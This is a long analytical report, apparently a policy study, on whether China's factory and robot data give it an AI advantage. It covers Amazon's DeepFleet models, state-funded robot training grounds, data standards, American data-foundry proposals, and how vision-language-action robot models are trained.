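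Huawei sells the network equipment that such a plant would use, and a marketing officer would pick a customer who did well. The press release doesn't give the plant's name, its size, the repair rate before the cameras arrived or what else changed in the meantime. A 20 percent fall could be from 1,000 repairs to 800, or from five to four, which might be luck. It's also unclear whether the "equipment" is the plant's machinery or its product. If the cameras, network and software cost 5 million renminbi, the plant would take five years to recover the money.

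The Huawei example has a more serious gap for Luong's purpose. Huawei describes a plant that benefited from installing AI inspection, but does not mention that the plant's pictures were used for further training or that a second version of the model beat the first. The example is therefore weak evidence that AI inspection is beneficial, and it provides no evidence about the feedback loop.

### Amazon's warehouse floors

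An American case is much better documented. Amazon moves goods in its warehouses with wheeled robots that slide under shelves and carry them to workers, or take parcels to the right chute. Hundreds of robots share a floor and get in each other's way. *DeepFleet* (2025) describes four models that Amazon Robotics trained on records from its own warehouses to predict how such a fleet will move.

The records are simpler than camera images. The floor is a network of locations with permitted routes between them. The data record each robot's position, direction and destination, and whether it is carrying a load. At each step, a robot can drive forward, turn, load, unload or wait. A model takes recent records as input, predicts the next steps and feeds its predictions back in until it has simulated a minute. The researchers compared these simulations with what happened over seven days on seven floors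 not used for training.

The four models differ mainly in how much of the floor they take into account for each robot. The position error below is the average distance between the predicted and the real path, after the best alignment in time. The congestion error is the relative error in a model's prediction of the share of time that robots lose to traffic. If robots lost 20 percent of their time, an error of 3.4 percent would mean a prediction between 19.3 and 20.7 percent.

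| Model | Input | Parameters | Robot-hours of training data | Position error | Congestion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | each robot and its nearest surroundings | 97 million | 5 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Graph-floor | the floor as a network of locations | 13 million | 2 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |
| Robot-floor | each robot plus the entire floor | 840 million | 700,000 | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
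| Image-floor | the floor as a picture | 900 million | 3 million | 25.0 m | 187% |

The largest model did worst and the second smallest did best on these two measures, though the robot-floor model was better at predicting when robots load and unload. Robots mostly react to what is near them, and a model designed around this wastes fewer parameters. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of design, because the researchers sized each model to fit the hardware they had at the time and trained it on a different amount of data. Still, a design that suits the problem seems to have mattered more here than a ninefold difference in size.

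The researchers then tested what happens as the two best designs grow. They trained graph-floor models of different sizes with the same amount of computation, found which size did best, and repeated this with more computation. The best size and the best amount of data both rose along a regular curve. Extrapolating that curve to 10^22 operations gives a model with about 1 billion parameters, trained on 6.6 million recorded episodes from warehouse floors. *DeepFleet* describes this as a few weeks' work for a small cluster. A hundred of the unrestricted chips from the inspection example could do it in about five weeks if the connections between them were fast enough. The robot-centric model's training runs were too short to establish such a curve.

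Amazon announced that it had deployed its one-millionth robot, in a fleet spread across more than 300 sites, and that DeepFleet would make the fleet's travel 10 percent more efficient. The efficiency figure is Amazon's forecast for its own product. The DeepFleet paper measures only how well the models predict robot movement, and describes the practical uses as still in development.

Amazon therefore has the kind of data that Luong describes, from machines that it builds itself and runs in its own buildings. It also has far more of this data than it used, since a million robots produce 5 million robot-hours in five hours of work.

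That surplus could still make chips scarce. In many studies of language models, the best model size grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data, so a hundred times the data requires about ten thousand times the computation. If the same held for warehouse robots, training on 660 million episodes would take about 10^26 operations, several times as many as Qwen3-Max took. Nobody has shown that the extra accuracy would be worth the expense, and this estimate extrapolates far beyond the hundredfold range of computing power on which the curve is based. But an owner of industrial data can escape the chip controls only as long as small models are good enough.

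### How much industry China has to learn from

China's factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59 percent of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The United States came second with almost 38,500. The federation's previous annual survey, reported in *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025), counted 2,027,000 robots at work in China in 2024, double the number three years earlier.

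Electronics plants took 96,400 of the new robots, carmakers 78,900 and the metal and machinery industry 78,700, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Chinese suppliers provided 55 percent of the total in 2025, down from 57 percent in 2024.

These counts show where data could come from, but they are weak evidence of how much anyone collects. A welding arm that repeats one programmed movement 3,000 times a day produces data with little variety, and its owner may not record it. The federation also counts factory robots separately from mobile warehouse robots, so the American figure excludes Amazon's million. In warehouse logistics, the United States may well have the larger supply of data under a single owner.

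The Chinese government has set itself targets for turning this base into AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and seven other bodies published them in January 2026, in *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). By 2027, they want:

- three to five general-purpose large models in deep use in manufacturing
- 1,000 industrial AI agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks of several steps on their own
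- 100 high-quality industrial datasets
- 500 typical applications that other firms can copy

Chinese officials presumably think most of what the factories record still needs a lot of work before it can be used for training. They would hardly need to plan for a hundred datasets if they already had usable training data from two million robots. Xinhua has reported a related plan for datasets in 20 key industries.

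Official adoption figures vary widely with the definition. At the end of 2025, 89.6 percent of major industrial firms had made some kind of digital upgrade, according to Xinhua's *China's manufacturing digital drive reaches mass adoption stage* (2026). In July 2026, an MIIT official said that AI had reached more than 30 percent of major large and medium-sized enterprises, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). The AI figure leaves out small firms, and a carmaker with AI on every line counts the same as one with a single trial. Even so, the two figures suggest that most large Chinese firms have connected machines but no AI that learns from them yet.

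### Whether the data compound

For China's advantage to compound as Luong expects, whoever is ahead has to pull further ahead. Ordinary learning curves run the other way. In many areas of machine learning, errors fall roughly as a power of the number of examples:

error rate = constant × (number of examples)^−0.3

The exponent differs from task to task, and 0.3 is only an illustration. With this value, ten times as many examples cut the error rate in half. A plant with ten times its rival's data might miss 1 percent of defects while the rival misses 2 percent. Once both have ten times as much data as before, they miss 0.5 and 1 percent. The leader still misses half as many defects as its rival, but the gap has shrunk from 1 percentage point to 0.5, and with more data it eventually becomes too small for casting buyers to notice.

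Rare defects are the best argument that China's size gives it an advantage. Suppose that one type of crack turns up in one of every fifty defective castings. The invented plant would then see it once in ten days and need almost 14 years to collect 500 pictures of it. A hundred plants that made the same casting and pooled their pictures would have 500 in 50 days. Engineers can manage with fewer real pictures, for example by drawing artificial cracks onto pictures of sound castings, or by training a model on sound castings alone to flag whatever looks unusual. But real examples of rare faults are valuable, and a country with a hundred such plants can collect them much faster than a country with three.

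This only works if pictures from one plant help in another, and they often help less than hoped. The second plant may have different lamps, another camera angle, shinier metal, or a customer who accepts scratches that the first plant's customer would reject. The model may also have learned to identify cracks by a shadow that happened to fall across them in the first plant. Fine-tuning on local pictures fixes much of this but requires new labelling in every plant.

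Amazon's models worked on warehouse floors that were not in their training data, which shows that industrial data can transfer between sites. But the conditions were about as favourable as they could be, because one company designed the robots, laid out the floors and decided what the software recorded. Chinese factories, by contrast, use machines from dozens of suppliers, and nearly half of their new robots come from foreign suppliers.

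*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) provides some direct evidence that more machines make for better models. The researchers trained robots with the help of human experts, then had up to 96 of them improve by learning from what the whole fleet did. The robots worked on five tasks that involved soft objects, precise alignment, tools and several stages. The researchers tested each version of the model in 120 trials on two robots that had not collected any training data. Success rates generally rose with the size of the fleet.

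Luong's argument needs results like this one, which comes from real machines. But the study covers only one well-run fleet in which all the experience went to the same developers, a situation unlike that of a thousand competing factories. The measurements are also fairly coarse: with 120 trials and a success rate of 80 percent, chance alone can move the result by about seven points in either direction, so small differences between fleet sizes mean little. The study does make it plausible that more experience keeps improving performance for longer in handling tasks, which can go wrong in a great many ways, than in sorting castings.

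### Who would pool the recordings

Casting makers that pooled their inspection pictures would risk their lead over competitors. They would also reveal how many bad parts their plants produce, which they would rather keep from customers, and sometimes the shape of a product that a customer hasn't announced. Tang Jie of Z.ai called China's scattered data a leading bottleneck for Chinese models. He was writing about large models in general, but the problem seems particularly bad in factories.

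The Chinese government has tried to create a market for data. It classed data as a factor of production in 2020, issued twenty policy measures on data in 2022, founded a National Data Administration in 2023 and opened a national register of public data in March 2025. Chinese cities have also set up data exchanges, where companies can list datasets for sale. These exchanges suit products that many buyers can use unchanged, such as weather records or company credit data, but they are a poor fit for inspection pictures. A buyer has to train its model on the pictures to find out whether they improve it, and after that it no longer needs to pay for them. The seller would also have to label and clean the pictures for a handful of possible customers, most of them its rivals.

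The 2023 accounting standards do not solve this problem. A company that records its data in its books may find it easier to borrow money, but years can pass without anyone training a model on the data.

Subsidies might achieve more. MIIT's plan includes a "Model-Data Resonance" initiative, under which companies appoint chief data officers and the authorities list the data that industry models require. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization supports shared facilities where several companies can pool their data and train models on it, along with rules for managing this. Officials pay for these facilities, which suggests that companies were not building them on their own. It is too early to tell whether companies will contribute their best data.

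Suppliers are a likelier route to learning from many plants. A company that sells inspection systems to two hundred plants can learn from all of them if its contracts allow it, without any plant giving its pictures to a competitor. The supplier doesn't even need to collect the pictures. Each plant can train its own copy of the model and send back only the parameter changes, which the supplier averages. MIIT wants more service companies that "understand AI and know industry" and offer fine-tuning to manufacturers. If the physical loop ever works at national scale, it will probably be because a few such suppliers grew large. Those suppliers could also sell the resulting models abroad, and foreign suppliers with many Chinese customers could try the same approach within the limits of Chinese data law.

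### Better factories and better general AI

Luong uses "advantage" to cover both better factories and better national AI capability. An inspection model that catches more cracks improves a factory, but it does not necessarily make a country better at AI.

AI's effect on factories is real but, on the available figures, modest. Luong cites an official count of more than 30,000 smart factories in China. If each saved 1 million renminbi a year, as the Guangdong plant is said to have done, the total would be 30 billion, or about a tenth of one percent of the more than 30 trillion renminbi of value that Chinese manufacturing adds each year. Inspection is only one use, and planning, maintenance and product design may bring more. Finding out would require comparing plants that introduced AI with similar plants that did not, over several years, and counting the cost of cameras, software and interrupted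 production. Without such a comparison, it is easy to credit AI with gains that good managers, who are also the ones who buy it early, would have achieved anyway.

This data has an even weaker link to general AI. Even a million pictures of castings teach a model only about castings, because they contain no language, no plans and no record of what happens when someone does something different. Warehouse records do show actions and their consequences, but they cover only a few kinds of action by similar robots. Luong reports that many Chinese researchers see AI in the physical world as a likely path to general intelligence, because they think a model has to act in the world to understand it. If they are right, the valuable data will come from robots that handle unfamiliar objects, and humanoid robots in particular produce little of that data without human guidance.

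Chinese planners do not seem to believe that small models will be enough either. Shanghai offers up to 40 million renminbi to companies that rent computing power to develop large industrial models and agents, twice the maximum it offers to industrial internet platforms for upgrading their tools. The inspection model needs only six days on one modest chip, so subsidies this large must be meant for much bigger projects. The first measure in MIIT's plan is to improve the supply of computing power, including high-end training chips. In its report on industrial AI, *工业智能创新发展报告 (2026 年)* (2026), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the ministry, expects that within three to five years factories will combine models that can reason about complex decisions, detailed simulations of the plant, and agents that carry out the decisions. Companies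 running such factories would compete with chatbot developers for the same chips.

### What a control would have to cover

The American government has no good way to restrict today's inspection models. The pictures come from Chinese cameras in Chinese plants, and the open models are already on Chinese servers. A chip rule covering the computers beside production lines would need a threshold of about 160 TPP, a thirtieth of the present upper limit. It would then also cover a great many ordinary laptops and games consoles. Chinese companies can make processors of this class themselves, so American sellers would lose a large market while Chinese factories would hardly slow down.

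Limiting access to data could work only where the data are American. Amazon's floor records are an example, but Amazon already has good reason to keep them private. Many of Luong's recommendations to Congress are therefore about using AI more in the United States. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission joins 17 national laboratories with companies and universities to apply AI to science, and Luong suggests a counterpart for manufacturing and logistics. American manufacturers would face the same problems with labelling, transfer and secrecy as Chinese ones, and would have about a ninth as many new robots a year to learn from.

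## State-funded robot training grounds in China

A robot needs to learn from recordings of human or mechanical hands working with many different objects before it can handle unfamiliar ones. Until recently, hardly anyone made such recordings. In China, local governments and companies now produce them in halls where people steer robots through household chores and factory jobs all day. They call these halls training grounds for embodied AI, meaning AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot.

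Developers of language models could start from text that people had written for other reasons. The internet holds roughly 300 trillion tokens of it, according to an estimate in *具身智能训练场研究报告* (2026), a study of the training grounds by CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute. The blogger Peike Li puts the amount of video online at about a billion hours. But a video of someone opening a jar doesn't show how hard the fingers press or how far each joint turns, and a robot's hand is shaped differently from a person's, so someone has to record those details one attempt at a time.

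### How a person's movements train a robot

Suppose the task is to put a cup into a dishwasher. The site's staff first write instructions on which hand to use, how fast to move and where the cup should stand. An operator then puts on a virtual-reality headset and picks up two hand controllers, and a robot copies the operator's arm movements, a method called teleoperation. Many times a second, the robot's computer saves what its cameras see, the angle of each joint and, if the robot has the sensors, the pressure on its fingers. The operator repeats the task, perhaps a few hundred times, with the cup in different places.

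Software then aligns the sensors' timestamps. A labeller cuts the recording into steps, such as "the right hand grips the cup", and marks whether the attempt succeeded. An inspector grades it. CAICT reports that some sites delete every attempt that departs from the instructions, while others keep the failures and the operator's efforts to recover from them.

The recordings go into training a robot model, which turns camera images, sensor readings and instructions into robot movements. The model receives one recorded moment and predicts the next movement, and the training program compares this with what the operator did:

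error = average of (predicted movement − recorded movement)²

A 20-second attempt with ten recorded moments a second gives 200 comparisons, and training reduces the error as in any other model. Developers call this imitation learning. Its main weakness is that small errors add up. If the robot's hand drifts two centimetres to the left of every recorded path, the model has no example of how to continue from there and may drift further. Recordings of slips and recoveries help the model handle such errors, so a site that deletes those recordings loses some of its most useful data.

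Teleoperation is slow and requires one operator per robot, so many sites also record people doing tasks with their own hands. CAICT compares the methods roughly as follows.

| Method | What it records | Cost | Difficulty of converting it for a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-mounted camera | video of what a person sees and does | low | high |
| Handheld gripper or sensor glove | path and grip of the hand, sometimes touch | low | high |
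| Motion-capture suit or cameras | movement of the whole body | medium | medium |
| Teleoperation | the robot's own images, joint angles and forces | high | low |
| Robots at work for customers | the same, with real disturbances and failures | highest | low |

One usable hour of teleoperation costs about 275 yuan ($39) at a large site, including wages and wear on the robots, and can cost thousands of yuan at a small one. A headset or handheld gripper costs tens of thousands of yuan and needs no robot, but using one still takes practice. CAICT notes that people who record themselves folding clothes with a handheld gripper can't fold as they would at home, because a robot couldn't learn from the result.

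### The number of sites and recordings

More than 70 training grounds had opened in China by the end of June 2026, and another 46 were under construction or planned, according to CAICT. About 86 percent of the sites whose settings are publicly known include factory tasks. Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, counted about two dozen state-funded centres in operation in December 2025. The number has clearly grown, but it may not have tripled, because CAICT also counts sites that companies built for themselves.

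The government plays a large part in this. Authorities in 18 provinces and province-level cities issued more than 40 policy documents on the subject between 2024 and June 2026. That June, national authorities told each province to pick at least 20 priority settings where robots can train and be tested, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026). The same month, they issued a plan for industrial datasets, whose draft describes data as a growing bottleneck for AI, especially for robots, according to CSET's *Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026).

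The robot maker AgiBot runs the best-known site, a data factory in Shanghai that produces about 50,000 recordings a day by Cory's account. DROID, a widely used research dataset, contains 76,000 recordings totaling 350 hours, which 50 people at 13 mostly American institutions spent a year collecting by steering robot arms. At the rate Cory gives, AgiBot makes that many recordings in about a day and a half. If its recordings are about as long as DROID's, which average 17 seconds, the factory produces about 230 hours a day, or 70,000 hours in a year of 300 working days.

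CAICT estimates that robot training requires about 10 million hours of recordings, and that the world now has between a few hundred thousand and a million hours of good ones. English-language reports such as *China's data regulator plans standards for embodied AI* (Stan, 2026) give the range as 100,000 to 1 million hours.

The estimate of 10 million hours is shakier than its official origin suggests. CAICT took it from an essay on the blogging platform Substack. The essay assumes that a robot model with 55 billion parameters would do for robots what ChatGPT did for chatbots, and that it would need about as many tokens as a language model of that size, which is 1.1 trillion. A robot that takes eight steps a second, at three tokens per step, produces 86,400 tokens an hour:

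1.1 trillion ÷ 86,400 ≈ 12.7 million hours

Nobody knows whether robots learn from tokens at the same rate as language models. The estimate also depends on how many steps per second the developer records. At 16 steps a second, the robot would produce 1.1 trillion tokens in half the hours, but it would put away no more cups per hour. The figure of 10 million hours is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. Gasgoo's *Embodied AI Faces More Than Just a Data Shortage* (July 2026) described companies that acted as if the threshold were 100 million hours.

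CAICT's estimate of the current stock of data looks too low, or rests on a strict definition of quality. CAICT itself reports that the American company Generalist AI had used more than 500,000 hours of data for a single model by April 2026. AgiBot and other companies that run training grounds helped write CAICT's study, and they benefit if officials believe there is a large shortage.

CAICT also expects the Chinese sites already in operation to record on the order of 10 million hours of data in 2026. If all of it were usable, China would close the gap by the end of the year. CAICT warns that staff must clean, align, label and check much of the material before it can be used for training, but doesn't estimate how much will be usable. One of these sites, the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, has more than 150 robot systems and 100 wearable devices, and wants to build a dataset of 1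 million hours. By September 2026 it had delivered nearly 30,000 hours to outside customers, according to Yicai Global's *China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026). Its total output is higher because it also records data for its own robots, but is probably still far from the target.

### Robots and operators for 10 million hours

The Substack essay assumes that each robot working for a customer yields two useful hours a day, 300 days a year, so it calculates that 12.7 million hours would take 21,200 robots. Each robot at a training ground can yield more hours a day because it does no other work. The table below gives the numbers for 10 million hours in one year, all from teleoperation. It assumes one operator for each running robot, 300 working days a year for robots and 250 for operators.

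| Useful hours per robot per day | Robots | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| 2, in one shift | 16,700 | 20,000 |
| 5, in one shift | 6,700 | 8,000 |
| 15, in three shifts | 2,200 | 8,000 |

Running extra shifts reduces the number of robots needed to collect a given amount of data, but not the number of operators. A site in Fujian plans to run each of its robots 24 hours a day, according to the Fujian government (2026), which makes sense as long as robots are expensive and operators' wages are low. Labellers, inspectors and technicians would be needed in addition to the operators.

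These numbers are manageable for China, which shipped 14,400 humanoid robots in 2025, according to Xinhua. Most training grounds that publish figures have around 100 robots, so 70 sites would have about 7,000. If each robot yielded five useful hours a day, they would produce 10 million hours in under a year. At 275 yuan an hour, those hours would cost 2.75 billion yuan, or about $390 million. *Embodied AI* (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025) reports that the city of Beijing alone has set up a fund of 100 billion yuan for AI and robotics.

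Other governments could also afford this data. Rintamaki's *The One Nine Thesis* puts the price of high-quality real-world robot data at $40 to $60 an hour, which it describes as ruinous for companies that rely on such data alone. At that price, ten million hours would come to $400 to $600 million, which is not much for a government. A determined rival could therefore buy the same number of hours, so China's advantage would have to come from the data's variety or quality, or from having started earlier.

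### Staged tasks and different robot bodies

The sites tend to record the same few tasks. CAICT complains that household settings concentrate on folding clothes and towels and tidying tables, because these tasks are easy to record and look good to visitors. A tidying task may involve only a few tables and a few arrangements of objects. Few sites record someone pulling tangled wet laundry out of a washing machine and hanging it up. According to research that CAICT cites, the variety of the data matters more than its volume in helping a robot cope with new situations. Ten thousand hours at the same five tables may therefore be less useful than one thousand hours at five hundred tables.

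Zhang Yufeng, who heads the robot company Unbounded Dynamics, told Yicai Global that collection sites lack the complexity of actual factories and shops. Xi Yue, a co-founder of the robot company Robotera, said robots can't start out learning in real workplaces because customers won't let them in until they work reasonably well. Xi would bring a robot to 70 points out of 100 before deployment and let real work take it to 90 or more. On this view, a training ground can be useful even if its tasks are artificial, because it makes robots good enough to collect better data in real workplaces.

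Recordings can also have faults that are not visible in the video. Alibaba's Qwen team checked whether the commands in open datasets matched the robots' recorded movements. For one type of arm in RoboMIND, the Beijing centre's open dataset, 81 percent of the data failed the test, according to CAICT. A model trained on such data learns to connect commands with the wrong movements. Developers around the world have downloaded RoboMIND more than 6 million times, according to Xinhua's *A glimpse of embodied intelligence robot data and training base in Beijing* (2026), so high download counts don't prove that a dataset is good.

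Data recorded on one robot may not work on another. The joint angles that bring a six-joint arm with a two-fingered gripper to a cup would send a seven-joint arm with a five-fingered hand somewhere else. Developers can get around part of this by recording where the hand is in space and letting each robot's own software work out the joint angles, which works best when the hands and cameras match. Researchers at Tsinghua University trained a model called RDT2 on more than 10,000 hours of data that people had recorded in homes with handheld grippers. The grippers had the same type of camera as the robots, and the model could then control different arms without further training. That is good evidence for transfer between arms with the same gripper, but it doesn't help much with recordings from many different robot hands.

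### Who writes the data standards

Common standards could make it easier to combine recordings from different sites. Cory told the commission that China had an enforceable standard as early as November 2024, when the industry ministry issued rules for synchronising, labelling and grading robot data. If so, it had had little effect by August 2026, when CAICT found that companies still divided tasks into steps, defined success and treated failed attempts differently from one another.

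Stan reports that in early September 2026, seven companies asked the National Data Administration for common standards and public data infrastructure. After meeting companies and research institutes on 10 September, the agency promised to advance such standards "in due course", according to Yicai's *国家数据局：适时推动具身智能数据标准建设，积极支持企业加大数据投入* (2026). Later that month, CNFOL's *具身智能有了国家标准* (2026) reported that China's market regulator and its standards agency had already published two national guidance documents, one on platforms that generate robot data and one on the quality of real recordings. The guidance is not binding. More than 40 organisations had also drafted an industry standard for dataset quality, which was due to take effect on 1 November.

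Several authorities are writing overlapping standards, so it may take a while before buyers can rely on any of them. Even a good standard can only make formats, clocks and labels consistent, so it won't add variety to repetitive data, such as a thousand recordings of the same towel.

### Liuzhou pays UBTech and owns part of it

The government of Liuzhou, a car-making city in southern China, paid for a data-collection centre that uses humanoids from UBTech, a listed robot maker. It also holds shares in UBTech through government-linked funds. Rui visited the centre in April 2026 and saw some "round-tripping" in this arrangement (*China's Humanoid Robots Aren't Ready*, 2026). As a hypothetical example, suppose a city invests 50 million yuan in a robot company and spends 40 million on a centre full of the company's robots. The company reports 40 million yuan of sales, and the city's shares look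 like a better investment, although no customer has yet bought a robot to do a job.

This makes it hard to judge demand from sales figures. The roughly 7,000 robots at training grounds would equal almost half of China's humanoid shipments in 2025. Their actual share of those shipments is smaller, because many are not humanoids and the sites didn't buy them all in one year, but it is probably not trivial. In Luong's physical loop, robots pay for themselves through useful work and produce data as a by-product, whereas the training grounds run robots to produce data and often buy them with public money.

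Rui learned that each task in Liuzhou takes 200 to 300 hours of demonstration and that many of the recorded movements are unusable. The city hopes to sell the data to other robot companies and use it to attract them. When Rui asked whether recordings from one company's robots would work on another's, the attitude was that someone could solve this later. If the recordings don't transfer, Liuzhou will have few buyers besides UBTech.

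Making money is hard even for a site with buyers. CAICT calculates that a site that cost 50 million yuan to build would need more than three years to recover the money if it sold its entire output of 100,000 hours a year. CAICT also expects sites that only sell recordings to lose their advantage once large numbers of deployed robots send back data from real work. Some sites' recordings may be valuable for only a few years.

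Local governments have strong reasons to build them anyway. Cheung (2025), in *Embodied Intelligence*, describes a "subsidy race" between provinces and cities, in which Suzhou, for instance, offers robotics research institutions up to 200 million yuan. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer warn of duplicated effort and note that many local governments are heavily in debt. They add that the same kind of competition wasted a great deal of money on electric cars but still left China with the world's leading industry. But bad training grounds may survive longer than bad carmakers did, because buyers can't judge robot data as quickly as they can judge a car on a test drive.

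### Collection in the United States and elsewhere

Cory says that China has industrialised the production of robot data in a way that the United States has not. That is true of public programmes. Private American efforts are large, however, and several of them rely on people with wearable devices:

- Tesla has workers in its California factory wear camera helmets, and some data collectors there have repeated a single simple movement for weeks.
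- Sunday Robotics has sent sensor gloves to more than 2,000 people and collected about 10 million recordings of housework from over 500 homes.
- Human Archive has signed up more than 120 Indian companies, including factories, hotels and building firms, whose workers wear cameras and sensor gloves on the job.

CAICT, which describes all three, also lists similar American sites. Tutor Intelligence runs 100 robots in one hall in Massachusetts, and Apptronik has a robot park in Texas with mock shops, homes and warehouses. LG is converting a research campus in Seoul for the same purpose.

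Published totals show how much wearable devices have increased the scale of data collection. itcanthink's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* reports how much data the American company Physical Intelligence collected in a year for its first model. Generalist AI had 270,000 hours for its November 2025 model, according to the investor Activant Capital, and almost twice as much five months later. The Chinese online retailer JD.com plans to film delivery workers, shop staff and households, according to the news site Huanqiu.

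| Collector | Method | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| DROID, an international research project | teleoperation | 350 |
| Physical Intelligence (US), first model | recordings from robots | about 10,000 |
| Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center | robots and wearable devices | nearly 30,000 delivered to customers |
| Generalist AI (US), model of April 2026 | recordings of people or robots handling objects | more than 500,000 |
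| Maniformer (China), a subsidiary of AgiBot | wearable devices, no robots | more than 1 million, by its own count |
| JD.com (China) | mainly head-mounted cameras | 10 million planned in two years |

The table shows that an American start-up reached half a million hours of data without a network of public training grounds. It doesn't show who is ahead, because an hour of head-mounted video is worth less than an hour recorded on a robot. Wearable devices reduce the advantage of having many robots, because people can record wherever there is work to film. But these people are harder to supervise, and CAICT found that scattered, briefly trained collectors often misunderstand the task, move jerkily or film the same scene repeatedly.

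Robots working for customers should eventually provide the best data, but neither China nor the United States has much of it yet. Figure AI has humanoids in a BMW plant in South Carolina, and China's Galbot has robots at the battery maker CATL. CAICT considers all such deployments too small to supply the industry with data. UBTech's founder has said that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people, according to *Embodied AI* (2026), a report by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China.

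### Chinese and American robot models

MERICS finds that Chinese robot models are lagging, though they ought to be pulling ahead if data were decisive and China had the most of it. It describes Chinese companies as strong in hardware but still short of general-purpose robot models, and says they look to American research for breakthroughs. Galbot, for example, uses separate models for grasping, moving around and working in shops. MERICS also cites a Chinese ranking in which American companies get an A for computing and data processing, ahead of Chinese ones, while in key mechanical components China gets a B and the United States a C.

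Rui came away with a similar impression after visiting Chinese robot makers in April 2026. The best humanoids kept their balance when visitors pushed them, but were much weaker at acting on their own and handling objects. A robot needs far more knowledge of the outside world to work in a cluttered kitchen than to do a backflip, which requires hardly any.

These are judgements by informed observers, which can lag behind a field that changes every few months. Some evidence points the other way. In tests by its developers, Tsinghua's RDT2 did better than π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence, at folding clothes, clearing tables and closing zips. Developers choose their own tests, and Physical Intelligence had already released a successor to π0.5. Still, the result suggests that the gap is small enough for a university group to close it on certain tasks. A fair comparison would run the newest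 models from both countries on the same robot, with the same amount of extra training, and have an independent party choose the tasks and count the failures.

It is also too early to conclude that the training grounds have failed, because most have been open for less than a year and developers need time to turn recordings into models. So far, China's lead in public collection sites has not produced a visible lead in robot models. Differences in money, researchers, algorithms or training compute could explain why.

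### Producing rival data

Washington could hardly stop these sites from recording data, because Chinese companies make the headsets, cameras and robots they need. A site that couldn't buy Meta's Quest 3 headset, for instance, could use ByteDance's Pico 4 Ultra. The more promising response is for other countries to obtain their own data.

The quickest way for American developers to get robot training data is to use what China releases for free. Anyone can download RoboMIND and AgiBot World, a series of datasets from AgiBot's Shanghai factory. Cory cites an analysis by the American research institute RAND that attributes such releases to state pressure to build shared infrastructure. Some Chinese data is also for sale abroad. The sensor company PaXini began exporting datasets through a free-trade zone in Tianjin in May 2026. But Beijing can restrict this supply. Cory notes that Chinese officials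 have wide discretion to classify data as "important", in which case it can't leave the country without a security assessment.

Cory proposes a National Industrial Robotics Data Foundry, which would collect robot data from American manufacturers and share it among them. Small and medium-sized firms have too few robots to produce enough training data alone, and large firms keep their data to themselves. Each company would keep its raw recordings on its own computers and share only model weights and anonymised data. The ARM Institute, a robotics consortium with more than 450 members and ties to the Pentagon, would run the foundry. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop a common data format, and five to eight regional centres would offer shared robots to firms that have none.

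The regional centres are probably the most useful part of Cory's proposal. Companies can share data without moving the raw recordings only if they have recordings worth sharing, and most small manufacturers don't. Eight centres with 100 robots each, at five useful hours per robot a day, would produce 1.2 million hours of data a year. That would cost $48 to $72 million at Rintamaki's prices, though Cory gives no budget. If member firms chose the tasks, the centres could also avoid the Chinese mistake of repeatedly recording tasks that manufacturers don't need, such as folding towels. Firms would instead request tasks they need robots to do, such as threading cables.

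Cory also somewhat overstates the contrast with China. CAICT reports that nearly every Chinese robot start-up has built its own collection site and guards its methods, so Chinese data are also held separately. A foundry that got American competitors to share data would be ahead of most Chinese efforts.

Cory recommended the foundry in testimony on 30 April 2026. It still needs a law and money from Congress, and then companies willing to take part. Luong's proposed manufacturing counterpart to the Genesis Mission also began as a recommendation. The existing mission can draw on the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientists, but these laboratories don't run car plants or warehouses. A manufacturing version would therefore need recordings from companies and contracts setting out who may use the resulting models. The two proposals would complement each other well, because the laboratories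 could train models on the foundry's recordings.

The European Union has so far concentrated on rules. Its Data Act governs who may use the data that a connected machine generates, but Stan reports that no European programme produces such data for robots. The EU's Data Union Strategy promised data labs, but these did not yet exist by September 2026. The closest European equivalent to a Chinese training ground is the RoboGym, a commercial facility that the German company NEURA Robotics is building with the Technical University of Munich. To help robot developers, the data labs would need a budget for robots and operators as well as access to existing records, because a legal right to a machine's data helps only if the machine has recorded data useful for training.

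## General robot models: the computing needed to train and run them

Recordings of robots and people at work become useful only once a developer trains a model on them. A general robot model is meant to handle many tasks and more than one type of robot, and training one takes thousands of times more computation than training the inspection model in a casting plant. Chip controls could make it harder for Chinese robot makers to train the model in a data centre and to run it on a chip inside the robot, which has to happen several times a second.

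### How a robot model is put together

Most current robot models are vision-language-action models. Physical Intelligence described a typical one in *π0.5* (2025). Its developers started with an open-weight vision-language model from Google that had about 3 billion parameters and could already answer questions about pictures. Such a model can tell a plate from a lid and identify where dirty plates belong, but it can't control a robot arm.

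The developers then trained the model on robot recordings, including about 400 hours from wheeled robots doing housework in roughly 100 homes. More than 97 percent of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, such as different robots and captioned pictures from the web. In this stage, the developers converted movements into tokens so the model learned to predict the next piece of a movement as it would predict the next word.

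In the second stage they add an action component, a smaller network that produces smooth paths for the joints. The squared error from the training grounds would cause trouble here. If half the operators reached around a cup on the left and half on the right, the movement with the smallest average error would go straight through the cup. Physical Intelligence avoids this with a method called flow matching. The training program mixes each recorded movement with random noise, and the network learns which direction leads from the noise to the movement:

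mixture = t × (recorded movement) + (1 − t) × noise, with t between 0 and 1

error = average of (predicted direction − (recorded movement − noise))²

To choose its next second or so of movement, the robot starts from random noise and adjusts it in ten small steps, each in the predicted direction. Depending on the noise, the resulting path goes to the left or the right of the cup, but rarely in between.

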